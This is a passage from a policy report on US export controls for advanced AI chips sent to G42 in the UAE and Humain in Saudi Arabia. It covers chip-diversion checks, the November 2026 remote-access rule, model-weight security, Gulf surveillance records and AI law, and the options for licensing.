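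One officer could still do a useful check by sampling. Suppose G42 has 35,000 chips and 200 are missing. If the officer picks about 520 serial numbers at random from a complete inventory and asks to see those chips, there is a 95% chance that at least one will be missing. An Nvidia GB300 rack holds 72 chips, so 520 chips would fill just over seven racks. A small team could check that many in a day or two.

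The same loss would be much harder to find on the full Abu Dhabi campus. If 200 chips were missing from two million, the officer would need to sample about 30,000 for the same chance of finding one missing. A sample of 300 would probably reveal a loss of 1%, but 1% of two million is 20,000 chips. BIS therefore needs more inspectors as the campus grows, or a way to count chips without visiting the site.

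A site's electricity use gives a rough indication of whether a large number of chips is missing. A GB300 rack draws roughly 130 to 140 kilowatts when busy, so a site that reports 35,000 working chips should use more than 60 MW. Much lower consumption would suggest that many of the chips were idle or somewhere else. Cooling needs and customer demand vary too much for this method to reveal a few missing racks.

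Sampling also depends on an honest inventory. If a diverted shipment never entered the list, an inspector who worked only from that list would find nothing wrong, so BIS would have to compare the list with Nvidia's sales records. Chips can also be diverted before they reach a data centre. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed, a Chinese company, made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. G42 was not involved, but if the reports are right, neither the size of the orders nor Nvidia's involvement prevented doubts about where the chips went.

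### Checking a chip's location from a distance

A trusted server can help to verify a chip's location by timing its replies. The server, which must be nearby, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be no more than 200 km away. A slow connection can only make the chip seem farther away than it is, so a chip in China could not appear to be in Abu Dhabi.

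A switched-off chip cannot reply to the check, so an operator would need to explain every failure to respond. The check also fails if someone extracts the secret key and uses it on another machine. And it cannot detect remote access, since it would correctly show that a chip is in Abu Dhabi even if a barred customer were renting the chip.

Still, location checks would cost little compared with sending inspectors to count two million chips. Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it had developed optional software for monitoring chips, including their location. The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, called for mandatory location checks on controlled chips. The July rule does not mention such checks, but BIS could make them a condition of Humain's next licence, or of a renewal of G42's approval in April 2027.

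### Why renting used to be easier than buying

According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A data centre could therefore rent chips to a customer in a country where Nvidia would have needed a licence to sell them.

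BIS closed part of this gap in November 2023, when it began to require licences for advanced chips going to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever those companies planned to use them. After the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, exporters were unsure whether that requirement still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

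A Chinese company's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi therefore could not receive the chips without a licence, but it could generally rent the same chips from an Emirati company. The general rules restricted these rentals only in narrow cases, such as training models for Chinese military intelligence. BIS could also forbid rentals in the chip owner's licence, as it reportedly did for G42 in 2025, but the July rule ended such licences for new deliveries to G42.

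### The November 2026 rule

The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to treat remote access more like physical shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, although BIS has to enforce it.

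The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. A Dubai subsidiary of a Shanghai company would count, but a French company would not count just because it employs a Chinese engineer.

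The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. It covers both direct and indirect access, and computing done "for" a company as well as "by" it. An operator that trained a model on a Chinese company's behalf would therefore need to count the chips it used, even if no one from the company logged in.

Whether Nvidia needs a licence to ship the chips depends on what it knows at the time about their future use, and it cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. The rule also requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly.

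According to Morrison Foerster, an operator that passes the threshold after delivery needs a licence too, even if it took no part in the original sale. The control also covers American chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value.

**Linked sites.** If data centres are networked to share work and data as a single system, the operator has to add up their computing power. Otherwise, the operator could stay below the threshold at each site while giving a customer far more computing power in total.

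**Existing customers.** The Bureau of Industry and Security gave data centres already above the threshold 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. An operator that continues without one will "face future export restrictions". In the rule, the bureau also threatens to put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List.

BIS may find the provision on existing customers difficult to defend. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. An operator could argue that BIS had advised for years that the regulations did not cover renting out computing power. Even if that argument succeeded, BIS could refuse the operator future licences, so an operator that wants more chips has a strong reason to comply.

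The rule does not ban Chinese customers. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each person. This exemption may be the hardest part to check, because the same chips can run a recommender system or train a language model. An operator therefore has to know who the customer is and what it is running.

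### What 12 million TPP means in chips

The number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends on each chip's TPP. Nvidia's H100, a chip from the generation before Blackwell, can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying by eight gives a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold.

The GB300 is less straightforward because people use the name for different things. Nvidia's GB300 "superchip" combines one ordinary processor with two AI processors (GPUs). In Nvidia's published figures, a rack of 72 GPUs performs about 1,080 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, or 15,000 trillion per GPU, excluding a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. Multiplying 15,000 by four bits gives each GPU a TPP of 60,000. The 8-bit figure is 40,000, but the regulations use the highest value.

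| Unit | TPP | Number that reaches 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 |
| GB300, counted as one GPU | 60,000 | 200 |
| GB300, counted as a superchip with two GPUs | 120,000 | 100 |
| GB300 rack with 72 GPUs | 4.3 million | 2.8 |

When the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s for each Gulf company, it did not say whether it meant single GPUs or superchips. Just Security's estimate that the chips would fill a data centre of about 100 MW fits single GPUs better, because 35,000 superchips would need more power than that. If it meant GPUs, each allotment came to 2.1 billion TPP, or 175 times the threshold, so a company could rent 0.5% of its allotment to Chinese customers without a licence under the new control.

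Whether the threshold is low enough depends on what the government wants to prevent. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train DeepSeek-V3, the model behind its breakthrough in January 2025. It used H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. At that rate, 760 H100s could do the same work in about five months. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing power in one data centre to train a model that was impressive two years ago, without an application to BIS.

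Training a frontier model would take far longer. The AI Diffusion Rule set 10<sup>26</sup> training operations as its line for controlling a model's weights, and 760 H100s running at 40% of their top 8-bit speed would need more than five years to reach it. The threshold therefore seriously hinders training frontier models, but does little to hinder training smaller models or running a finished model for a limited number of users.

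The rule is less clear about operators with several small customers. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to computing power for "companies", which suggests that an operator has to add up its Chinese customers' computing power. If BIS counts each customer separately, ten companies could each rent 200 GPUs from the same site. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could settle this in a later version.

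### How the rule applies to G42

G42 is still subject to the new control despite its licence-free access, because the control is in section 744.24 and the July rule left Part 744 of the export regulations in force.

Suppose Core42 has 10,000 GB300 GPUs in Abu Dhabi and some of its customers have Chinese parent companies.

| GPUs rented to those customers | Computing power | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
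| 150 at one site | 9 million TPP | No |
| 250 at one site | 15 million TPP | Yes |
| 150 at each of two linked sites | 18 million TPP | Yes |
| 2,000, used only for an online shop's recommendations | 120 million TPP | No |

If Core42 signed the contract for 250 GPUs before ordering the chips and Nvidia knew about it, Nvidia would need a licence to ship them. If Core42 found the customers after delivery, Core42 would have to apply for the licence.

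The rule has made part of the criticism that Just Security published in August out of date. From 10 July to 19 November 2026, G42 could receive new chips without the limits on Chinese remote access in its earlier licences, and no general rule replaced those limits. The conditions on chips that G42 had already received under its 2025 licence may have continued to apply, but they are secret, so outsiders cannot tell.

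The rest of the criticism still applies, because the new control requires G42 to investigate its customers but not to give BIS a customer list or let an auditor examine its records. BIS's terms for Chinese buyers of H200 chips, published in January (Federal Register, 2026), are stricter in this respect because they require exporters to disclose certain remote users.

An auditor could check compliance fairly easily if G42 opened its records. A cloud company has to record which customers are using which chips to bill them and avoid assigning the same machine to two of them at once. The auditor could identify the customers with Chinese parent companies, multiply the number of chips they used by the TPP of each chip, and see whether the total ever exceeded 12 million. The difficult part would be tracing who owns each customer. Signs of trouble would include a small company with no obvious need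 for several hundred GPUs, or a customer whose bills someone else pays.

G42 reportedly already screens its customers and watches for very large training runs, so it may have most of this information. BIS's best opportunity to see it is the renewal of G42's approval, which expires on 6 April 2027, seven weeks after the 90-day period ends. BIS could require an audited customer list before renewing the approval.

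Humain faces the same control, and BIS could ask for its customer list with the next licence application.

### How someone could steal a model

Model weights are easier to steal than chips because they are data, whereas a thief has to move and power chips to use them. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, occupies a terabyte. A thief could copy it in just over two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. The original would still work, so its owner might not notice.

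An operator can make this much slower by limiting how fast data may leave the machines that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, copying the same model would take more than nine days. The connection could still send about 400 pages of text every second, enough for many people using a chatbot. A large service would need a higher limit, especially if it produced images or video, and the operator would then have to watch more closely for unusual traffic.

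Encryption protects stored weights, but a chip must decrypt them to run the model. Nvidia's recent chips can keep the decrypted data in a protected area that the operator's staff cannot normally read. The developer releases the key only after verifying that the chip is running approved software. OpenAI could use this method to depend less on G42's staff in Abu Dhabi, though it would be less reliable against an attacker with plenty of time and direct access to the hardware.

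Direct access matters more in a foreign data centre than in the developer's own, because the host state has power over the building and its staff. A developer that considers only criminals and Chinese hackers would leave out the host government, which has the easiest physical access to the machines.

### The Regulated Technology Environment

G42 and Core42 call their system for protecting American technology the Regulated Technology Environment. It presumably includes the screening and monitoring that G42 described while awaiting its first chip approval. Those measures address all three ways a safeguard can fail.

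Checks on staff and visitors make it harder to remove a chip or copy weights, and checks on customers help prevent barred companies from renting computing power. It is unclear which published security standard, if any, the environment meets, and G42 does not appear to have named an independent auditor for it. Microsoft's reported right to audit G42 may not cover chips that G42 buys for itself.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, would provide a useful standard. It examines 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

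| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised criminal groups and malicious insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND doubted that any company could reach SL5 at the time without years of work and government help. Since Washington's main worry about the Gulf is Chinese espionage, a data centre there that holds a frontier model should reach at least SL4. Screening staff helps stop insiders and would be part of SL3, but it does not show that the whole system reaches SL3. A foreign agency could still break in through unpatched software without recruiting an employee.

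The levels also show why a list of precautions is not enough to establish how secure a data centre is. Two data centres might both encrypt their weights and require two people to approve access, yet one might keep the keys on a machine that is easy to hack. Someone has to attack the system and report how far they got. G42 could let an outside team do this at one of its sites and publish the security level the site reached, while keeping the details secret.

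### Weights after the November rule

The November rule tightened the controls on computing power but removed the export classification for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had created that classification in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, for certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so removing the classification did not take a working protection away from any developer.

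An export classification for model weights might have required a developer to get BIS's permission before placing a frontier model's weights in a foreign data centre. BIS could have refused until an outside team had tested the building's security. The classification would not have stopped thieves, who would already be breaking the law. For now, OpenAI can send both its chips and its weights to Abu Dhabi without applying for a licence for either, and it has to decide for itself whether the site is secure enough.

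OpenAI has good reason to be careful, because a stolen model could help its competitors. But a theft could also harm people with no connection to OpenAI, for example if the thief removed the model's refusals and used it for cyberattacks. A company under pressure to open a data centre on time might therefore accept a greater risk of theft than the public would.

BIS could use the chip licences for xAI's planned site with Humain in Saudi Arabia to require an independent test against RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) before xAI puts a frontier model's weights there. In the UAE, BIS would have to add this requirement to the terms for approved entities.

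## Surveillance, repression and AI law in the two states

A security test can show whether thieves or barred customers could break into a data centre, but it does not protect against a permitted customer misusing the chips. In both Gulf states the government is a permitted customer, and it also controls the police and courts that would have to investigate any misuse.

### Who could expose misuse

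In democracies, journalists, judges, legislators and campaign groups uncover most surveillance scandals. Two research projects measure how freely such people can work. Freedom House, an American organisation, has outside analysts give each country up to four points on each of 25 questions about its elections, courts, press, associations and personal freedoms. Expert advisers then check the analysts' conclusions, according to Global Democracy Coalition's *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026). V-Dem, based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, relies on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with the strength of checks on the government, such as independent courts.

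Freedom House gives the UAE 18 points out of 100 (*United Arab Emirates*, 2026) and Saudi Arabia 9 (*Saudi Arabia*), the same as China (*Freedom in the World 2026*, 2026). *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) ranks the UAE 155th of 179 countries on V-Dem's index, Saudi Arabia 167th and China 171st.

| Measure | UAE | Saudi Arabia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House total (out of 100) | 18 | 9 | 9 |
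| Political rights (out of 40) | 5 | 1 | −2 |
| Civil liberties (out of 60) | 13 | 8 | 11 |
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index (0 to 1) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| V-Dem score for checks on government and civil liberties (0 to 1) | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Four of Freedom House's questions, on independent courts, free media, freedom for non-governmental organisations and openness in government, bear directly on whether anyone could expose misuse of AI. The UAE scores 0 out of 16 on these questions, and Saudi Arabia scores 1, for its courts. The UAE's higher overall score than Saudi Arabia comes partly from religious freedom and safeguards against corruption, which would do little to reveal a secret surveillance programme.

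Reporters Without Borders ranked the UAE 158th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2026, up six places (State Media Monitor, 2026). Saudi Arabia fell 14 places to 176th (State Media Monitor, *Saudi Arabia*, 2026).

The UAE scores slightly better than China on V-Dem's index, by more than the margin of uncertainty. Saudi Arabia's score is so close to China's that the margins overlap. These scores give little reason to expect either Gulf state to be much more accountable than China.

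The United States is far ahead of all three, though by less than it used to be. V-Dem gives it 0.57 on the main index and 0.75 for checks on government. Nord and colleagues class it as something other than a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years, and they found that the score for Congress's constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025.

The scores depend on expert judgement, and they describe governments, not companies. A developer in Abu Dhabi could test its models well despite the country's weak courts. But if it stopped testing them, or a ministry misused them, people in the country would have few safe ways to make that public.

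### Hacking and spying by the UAE

Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates*, a study of the internet there, draws on evidence from journalists, courts and technical researchers. One of its main cases is Project Raven, in which former American intelligence agents hacked phones and computers for the UAE. The Emirati company DarkMatter managed their work from 2016, and Reuters revealed the project in January 2019. About 80% of DarkMatter's customers were Emirati government agencies.

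In 2021 three of the Americans agreed to pay about $1.7 million to avoid US prosecution, partly for providing hacking services without an export licence. So American export law has already been useful against a Gulf government's surveillance, though it punished only the people who helped.

In December 2019 The New York Times reported that ToTok, a free calling app, passed users' conversations and movements to Emirati spies. The UAE blocks the calling features of many foreign apps, so residents installed ToTok. It did not need to hack their phones because they gave it access to their contacts, microphones and locations. Apple and Google removed it from their stores.

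The Associated Press reported in January 2020 that company records listed Group 42 (G42) as ToTok's only registered shareholder, and that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had previously run a DarkMatter subsidiary. A researcher at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital espionage, linked three companies behind the app to Sheikh Tahnoun. ToTok's co-creator denied that the app was a spying tool, and the Emirati telecoms regulator said the country's laws prohibit unlawful interception.

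The ownership records are stronger evidence than the spying allegation, which came from unnamed American officials and the newspaper's own investigation. Neither shows that G42's current data centres are used to spy on anyone. But G42 now asks foreign governments to trust its screening of customers, and its largest potential customer is the state that reportedly benefited from ToTok.

The UAE has also bought spyware. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything. An earlier version required the owner to click a link. In 2016, someone sent the Emirati activist Ahmed Mansoor text messages with links that promised secrets about tortured prisoners. He forwarded the messages to Citizen Lab, which found that the links would have installed Pegasus.

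The best evidence comes from a family court case in London. In 2021 the High Court of England and Wales found that agents of Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the ruler of Dubai and the UAE's prime minister, had used Pegasus against six phones belonging to his former wife Princess Haya, her lawyers and her security staff. The sheikh denied the allegations and argued that the court had an incomplete picture. NSO ended its contract with the UAE. In the summer of 2021, the Emirati foreign ministry called broader reports of spying on journalists "categorically false".

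The spying may have continued after that contract ended. In April 2023 Citizen Lab found servers in the UAE for spyware from QuaDream, another Israeli company. Their location suggests that QuaDream had a customer there, but does not show which agency it was or whom it targeted.

### Saudi Arabia's agents inside Twitter

The Saudi government used employees of Twitter, a US company, to get information about some of its critics. According to US prosecutors, Ali Alzabarah, an engineer, looked up the private data of more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, including those of Saudi dissidents. He left for Saudi Arabia before he could be arrested. His colleague Ahmad Abouammo accepted an expensive watch and at least $300,000 from a Saudi official. In 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other charges.

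The Twitter case shows a risk for American companies that plan to run data centres in Saudi Arabia. Although Twitter was American and had its servers and managers outside the kingdom, a few employees gave Riyadh access to user data. At a Saudi site, xAI or a cloud company would also have local staff whom the state could arrest. Limiting what any one employee can see would protect customers from their own government as well as from Chinese spies.

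Citizen Lab found in 2018 that a Saudi-linked operator had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a dissident in Canada who was in touch with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Saudi agents killed Khashoggi in Istanbul that October. American intelligence agencies concluded that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs the fund that owns Humain, had approved an operation to capture or kill him. The Saudi government rejected that conclusion and said the officials responsible had exceeded their authority.

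In 2020 Citizen Lab reported that hackers had put Pegasus spyware on 36 phones belonging to people at the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera. With medium confidence, it attributed some of the attacks to Saudi Arabia and others to the UAE. When newspapers published further Pegasus findings the next year, a Saudi official denied them and said the kingdom's policies did not condone such practices.

The evidence in all these cases came from abroad, from courts in London and San Francisco, researchers in Toronto, and foreign journalists. They could draw on phones, an American company's records or a lawsuit between people living in Britain. A surveillance system that ran entirely inside an Emirati or Saudi data centre might leave no such sources outside the country.

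### Newer cases, and the evidence on AI

Both governments still imprison people for what they write online. In March 2025 the UAE's Supreme Court upheld 15-year sentences for Mansoor and four other human rights defenders, according to Freedom House's later internet freedom report, *United Arab Emirates*. The authorities accused them of supporting a terrorist organisation. Mansoor had been in prison since 2017. Freedom House cut the country's internet freedom score to 28 out of 100, mainly because of these sentences.

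In *Saudi Arabia*, Freedom House gives the country a score of 25. A Saudi court sentenced a newspaper cartoonist to 23 years in prison after a secret trial, and another court sentenced a British citizen to 10 years over a deleted post. In June 2025 the state executed the journalist Turki al-Jasser on charges of treason and terrorism over what he had published online. The authorities also freed dozens of imprisoned activists and social media users between December 2024 and February 2025, though some then faced travel bans.

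Freedom House does not report that AI helped to identify any of these people. No public investigation appears to have tied arrests in 2025 or 2026 to the American chips that G42 and Humain have received. Dubai's police have used cameras with facial recognition since 2018, so AI surveillance in the Gulf began well before the chip deals. The evidence of newer abuses concerns repression of online speech, and claims about AI's role in it are mostly about what these governments could now do.

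### What a government could do with a few chips

Secret police have always had more messages than people to read them, and language models remove much of that limit. Freedom House puts the UAE's population at 9.4 million. Suppose each person writes 1,000 tokens a day in messages and posts, or 9.4 billion in total. If one GB300 chip processes 10,000 tokens per second, a cautious figure for a medium-sized model, it can process 864 million a day, and eleven chips could process all of it. Saudi Arabia, with 36.4 million people, would need about 42 chips, so one rack of 72 could cover both countries.

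Collecting the messages would be harder than reading them, because encryption hides the content of many private conversations. This is why governments buy spyware. Ordinary calls are easier to obtain. Freedom House reports that the licence of Etisalat, one of the UAE's two main telecoms companies, requires it to store call logs and give the regulator technical access to data. Analysing video from hundreds of thousands of cameras would take many more chips than reading text.

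By this calculation, the 35,000-chip limit of November 2025 could have slowed frontier training but would have done almost nothing to restrict the reading of messages. Refusing all American chips would not stop this surveillance either, because a government could get a few dozen weaker chips elsewhere. Limits on use could at least keep American companies and their best models out of that work, and could give outsiders grounds to ask questions.

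### Data and AI law in the UAE

The UAE has had a minister for AI since 2017 and has published strategies and a charter of principles. It does not appear to have a general AI statute that requires developers to test frontier models or report serious incidents. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own civil laws, has binding rules for AI systems that process personal data. Those rules are meant to protect privacy and apply only in the zone.

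The UAE's first federal data protection law took effect in January 2022. It regulates how companies collect, process and transfer personal data, but it does not apply to government data or to government bodies that handle personal data.

Other laws make it dangerous to investigate the state. Unlawful access to government data can bring at least ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1.4 million. Countries commonly punish people who hack government systems, but an engineer who copied records to show that an agency was misusing an AI model would risk the same sentence as a hacker, with no independent court to weigh the public interest.

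Abu Dhabi's AI council makes policy under Sheikh Tahnoun, and the federal Cyber Security Council works on digital security. Neither appears to operate a testing body like Britain's AI Security Institute, which examines frontier models for dangerous abilities. Researchers at the university in Abu Dhabi could probably help build one, but they could not compel G42 to hand over a model or delay its release.

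### Saudi Arabia's drafts

Saudi Arabia has a worse record on political freedom than the UAE but has published more detailed proposals for AI safety. The main regulator, the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), released several of its documents in 2026, which the government named the Year of Artificial Intelligence.

| Document | Status by late July 2026 | Duty to test models |
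|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Law | In force | None |
| Responsible AI Policy | Draft | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| National AI Risk Management Framework | Published, not binding | None |
| AI Cybersecurity Guidelines | Draft, not binding | None known |
| AI-First Policy | Draft, mainly for government agencies | None known |
| Global AI Hub Law | Draft from 2025, not enacted | None known |

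The draft Responsible AI Policy is the most important of these. It would apply to government bodies as well as companies and individuals, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation* (2026). Developers could not release a high-risk system until SDAIA had received and accredited its safety report and test results. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* (2026), SDAIA could order the suspension of a dangerous system, and large companies would have to comply with the policy first.

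This policy was still a proposal in July 2026. SDAIA began considering the responses on 3 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Responsible AI Policy* (2026). If the policy had been in force, Humain might have needed approval before releasing humain-m3.

If "high-risk" covers systems for hiring staff or diagnosing patients but not general models that could help to make weapons, SDAIA could enforce the policy strictly without reducing the most severe risks. It is also unclear whether SDAIA has the staff or computing power to run its own tests rather than just check companies' results.

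SDAIA has conflicting roles too. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) says SDAIA regulates AI, runs national data infrastructure through one of its agencies and is supposed to attract about $20 billion in investment. SDAIA also developed the early versions of ALLaM, now Humain's language model. An official who refused to accredit ALLaM would delay a product that SDAIA created and the crown prince's fund now owns.

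The other documents add little on how to test models. Under the July 2026 risk framework, organisations should score each risk by its probability and impact. *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*, a guide by the law firm Gowling WLG, points out that the framework sets no performance benchmarks or rules for testing models. DGA Group expects binding rules to follow such non-binding documents in time. The draft AI-First Policy would make AI the default consideration for public services, which could expand the government's use of AI before those rules are in place.

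Saudi Arabia's data protection law is broader than the UAE's because it covers public bodies. However, those bodies can process personal data without consent when they need it for security purposes, and a ministry that wanted to monitor critics would probably claim such a purpose.

### The Global AI Hub Law

Saudi Arabia's only draft law with "AI" in its name is mostly about data centres. The lawyer O'Connell notes in *KSA* that the term appears only in the draft's title. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* confirms that the country has no AI-specific law and had not enacted this draft.

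Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would create "data embassies". Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* defines one as a data centre in one country under the legal control of another, an arrangement that Estonia and Luxembourg introduced in 2017. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) describes three forms in the Saudi version. In the simplest, a foreign government would run the whole site itself.

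Such a law could improve accountability at an American site if it gave American judges authority over the data there and kept Saudi officials out. It would not help Saudi citizens whose data a ministry held elsewhere. Depending on the final text, it might also exempt the site from Saudi AI rules. A developer could then avoid SDAIA's tests by choosing American law, which has no federal testing requirement.

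### Could an autocracy be good at AI safety?

An autocracy can adopt safety rules quickly because its rulers do not have to persuade an elected legislature. China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and put a revised version into force that August, requiring security assessments for some services offered to the public. Gulf rulers could move at least as fast. Sheikh Tahnoun could probably require every G42 model to pass an outside test by telling the company to arrange it.

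These rulers also have reasons to want safe AI models. Most drinking water in the UAE comes from desalination plants, so a cyberattack on a few of them could endanger cities. A pandemic would empty the airports and hotels that Dubai depends on. A ruling family that expects to govern for decades has more to lose from such a disaster than an executive who may soon leave the job.

However, because the rulers can act quickly, their inaction is harder to excuse. The two presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025, yet no Emirati law is known to require safety tests for the models that will run there. Saudi Arabia published a promising draft for comment in April 2026 but had not adopted it by July. Rulers can also cancel a rule as quickly as they adopt it, or exempt a company they own.

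Gulf rulers may define safety differently from G42's framework. China's rules require generated content to reflect "core socialist values", and Gulf rulers might likewise worry more about a model that helps citizens to organise than about one that helps the police to find them. Their strong interest in order is therefore a stronger reason to expect controls on model output than to expect tests for biological or cyber risks.

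The UAE's nuclear programme suggests that outsiders can sometimes verify an autocracy's promises, although critics argue that they never can. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the UAE gave up uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel, the two main routes to material for a bomb. It also accepted wider inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return it received foreign nuclear technology, and its reactors have operated under those terms. Saudi Arabia long resisted making the same promise on enrichment.

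The nuclear case shows that an autocracy will accept intrusive checks when it wants the technology enough. Inspectors could probably make similar checks at a G42 or Humain data centre by counting chips, reading customer records and watching model tests. They would have much more trouble detecting surveillance run on a secret government cloud, because the state would classify the evidence and the victims might never learn they had been watched. The critics are mostly right about the state's own use of AI but mostly wrong about companies that agree to inspections.

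### Human rights terms in the chip deals

The July 2026 rule approves all Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, for licence-free access to advanced chips. Its published text neither forbids them to use the chips for domestic surveillance or censorship nor requires information about their human rights record. The AI Diffusion Rule would have made approved operators responsible for preventing such uses, but BIS dropped it before those duties took effect.

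Agencies can now also receive items controlled for "crime control" under the STA exception, according to the Federal Register. That category includes some police equipment. The rule leaves the Entity List in force, so BIS could still cut off an agency that abused its citizens' rights. BIS used the list in 2019 against Chinese police bodies in Xinjiang, and in 2021 against NSO Group for supplying spyware that governments used on journalists. The UAE had been one of NSO's customers before BIS approved the whole Emirati government in 2026.

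The rule does not restrict military use by the UAE, and BIS apparently wants some military use, since it expects the wider STA access to "better equip the UAE defense establishment to support U.S. interests". The general controls on weapons of mass destruction still apply, but no published term covers AI for choosing targets or for analysing intelligence in other wars. In January 2024 a United Nations panel of experts said that allegations that the UAE had armed a militia in Sudan's civil war were credible. The UAE denies the allegations.

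Secret terms might exist, but a confidential promise not to spy on citizens would be of little use, because citizens and journalists could not cite it or report a breach.

If an Emirati ministry used OpenAI's models to track dissidents, OpenAI could close its account. That would not stop a ministry that ran an open model on its own chips. The July rule allows the ministry to buy the chips, and Abu Dhabi has released open models that it could download.

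Saudi Arabia's published agreements with Washington do not appear to mention human rights either, but BIS can raise them when it reviews licence applications for chip exports to the kingdom. Under a policy that BIS adopted in 2020, officials consider human rights when they review most export applications. They could ask which Saudi ministries will use Humain's next chips, and approve the export on condition that the interior ministry does not run its surveillance systems on them. They cannot do the same for an Emirati ministry's order, because it requires no application.

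## Choosing the terms of access

When Humain next orders chips, American officials can ask what Saudi ministries will do with them, refuse the order, require an American company to run the chips, or copy the UAE's terms and stop asking how the chips will be used. They will have the same four choices for G42 when its approval expires in April 2027.

### The four choices

| Choice | What it secures | What it costs | How it fails | Who favours it |
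|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse frontier chips | Chips and model weights stay out of the host state's physical reach | Sales and most American influence over the buyers | Buyers rent American chips abroad or turn to Chinese ones | Few people outright |
| Allow only US-run sites | An American company controls the accounts and can close them | Gulf companies cannot run frontier computing themselves | The host state puts pressure on local staff, or is the customer | Officials wary of selling directly to G42 in 2025 |
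| License sales with conditions | Officials can check each order and inspect earlier ones | Delays, and the salaries of inspectors | Officials keep the terms secret, waive them or never check | Soliman, if the terms are public |
| Grant licence-free access | Speed, and a larger market for American chips | Information about the buyer, and an easy way to refuse | Nobody notices a problem | The Trump administration, the UAE and G42 |

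The Foundation for Defense of Democracies came closest to the first choice when it urged the US government to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. Refusal would keep new chips away from the Emirati and Saudi police, but both governments could still get computing power. The November 2026 control on remote access covers customers from China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries, so G42 could apparently still rent American chips in France or Texas.

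Refusal would also hurt American chipmakers. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS, objects even to a much milder limit that would require sellers to offer chips to American customers before exporting them. The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* warned in November 2024 that an overprotective policy could push Gulf states towards the markets of American adversaries.

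President Trump has made the second choice harder to plan for. On 20 November 2026 he threatened "a tremendous tax" on American technology companies that build AI data centres abroad, because "China will take all of them". He gave no details and had not yet told his own officials, according to Newsday's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries will* (2026). *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside* (Rainey, 2026) reports that Trump also wants the most advanced AI to stay in American hands.

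The tax could have the opposite effect in Abu Dhabi. Microsoft would owe the tax on a new data centre it built and ran there, while G42 could build one without paying. If G42 became an American company to keep its chip approval, it might owe the tax too.

Licensing is the most flexible choice, because BIS can use a licence to require an American operator or refuse part of an order. It also forces American officials to debate exports. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the earlier licences for companies like G42 were contentious, partly because those companies might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that licence-free access left no room for such a debate within the administration. Licence-free access saves G42 months of waiting, but it removes the stage at which a sceptical official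 could demand a new condition.

### The case for access

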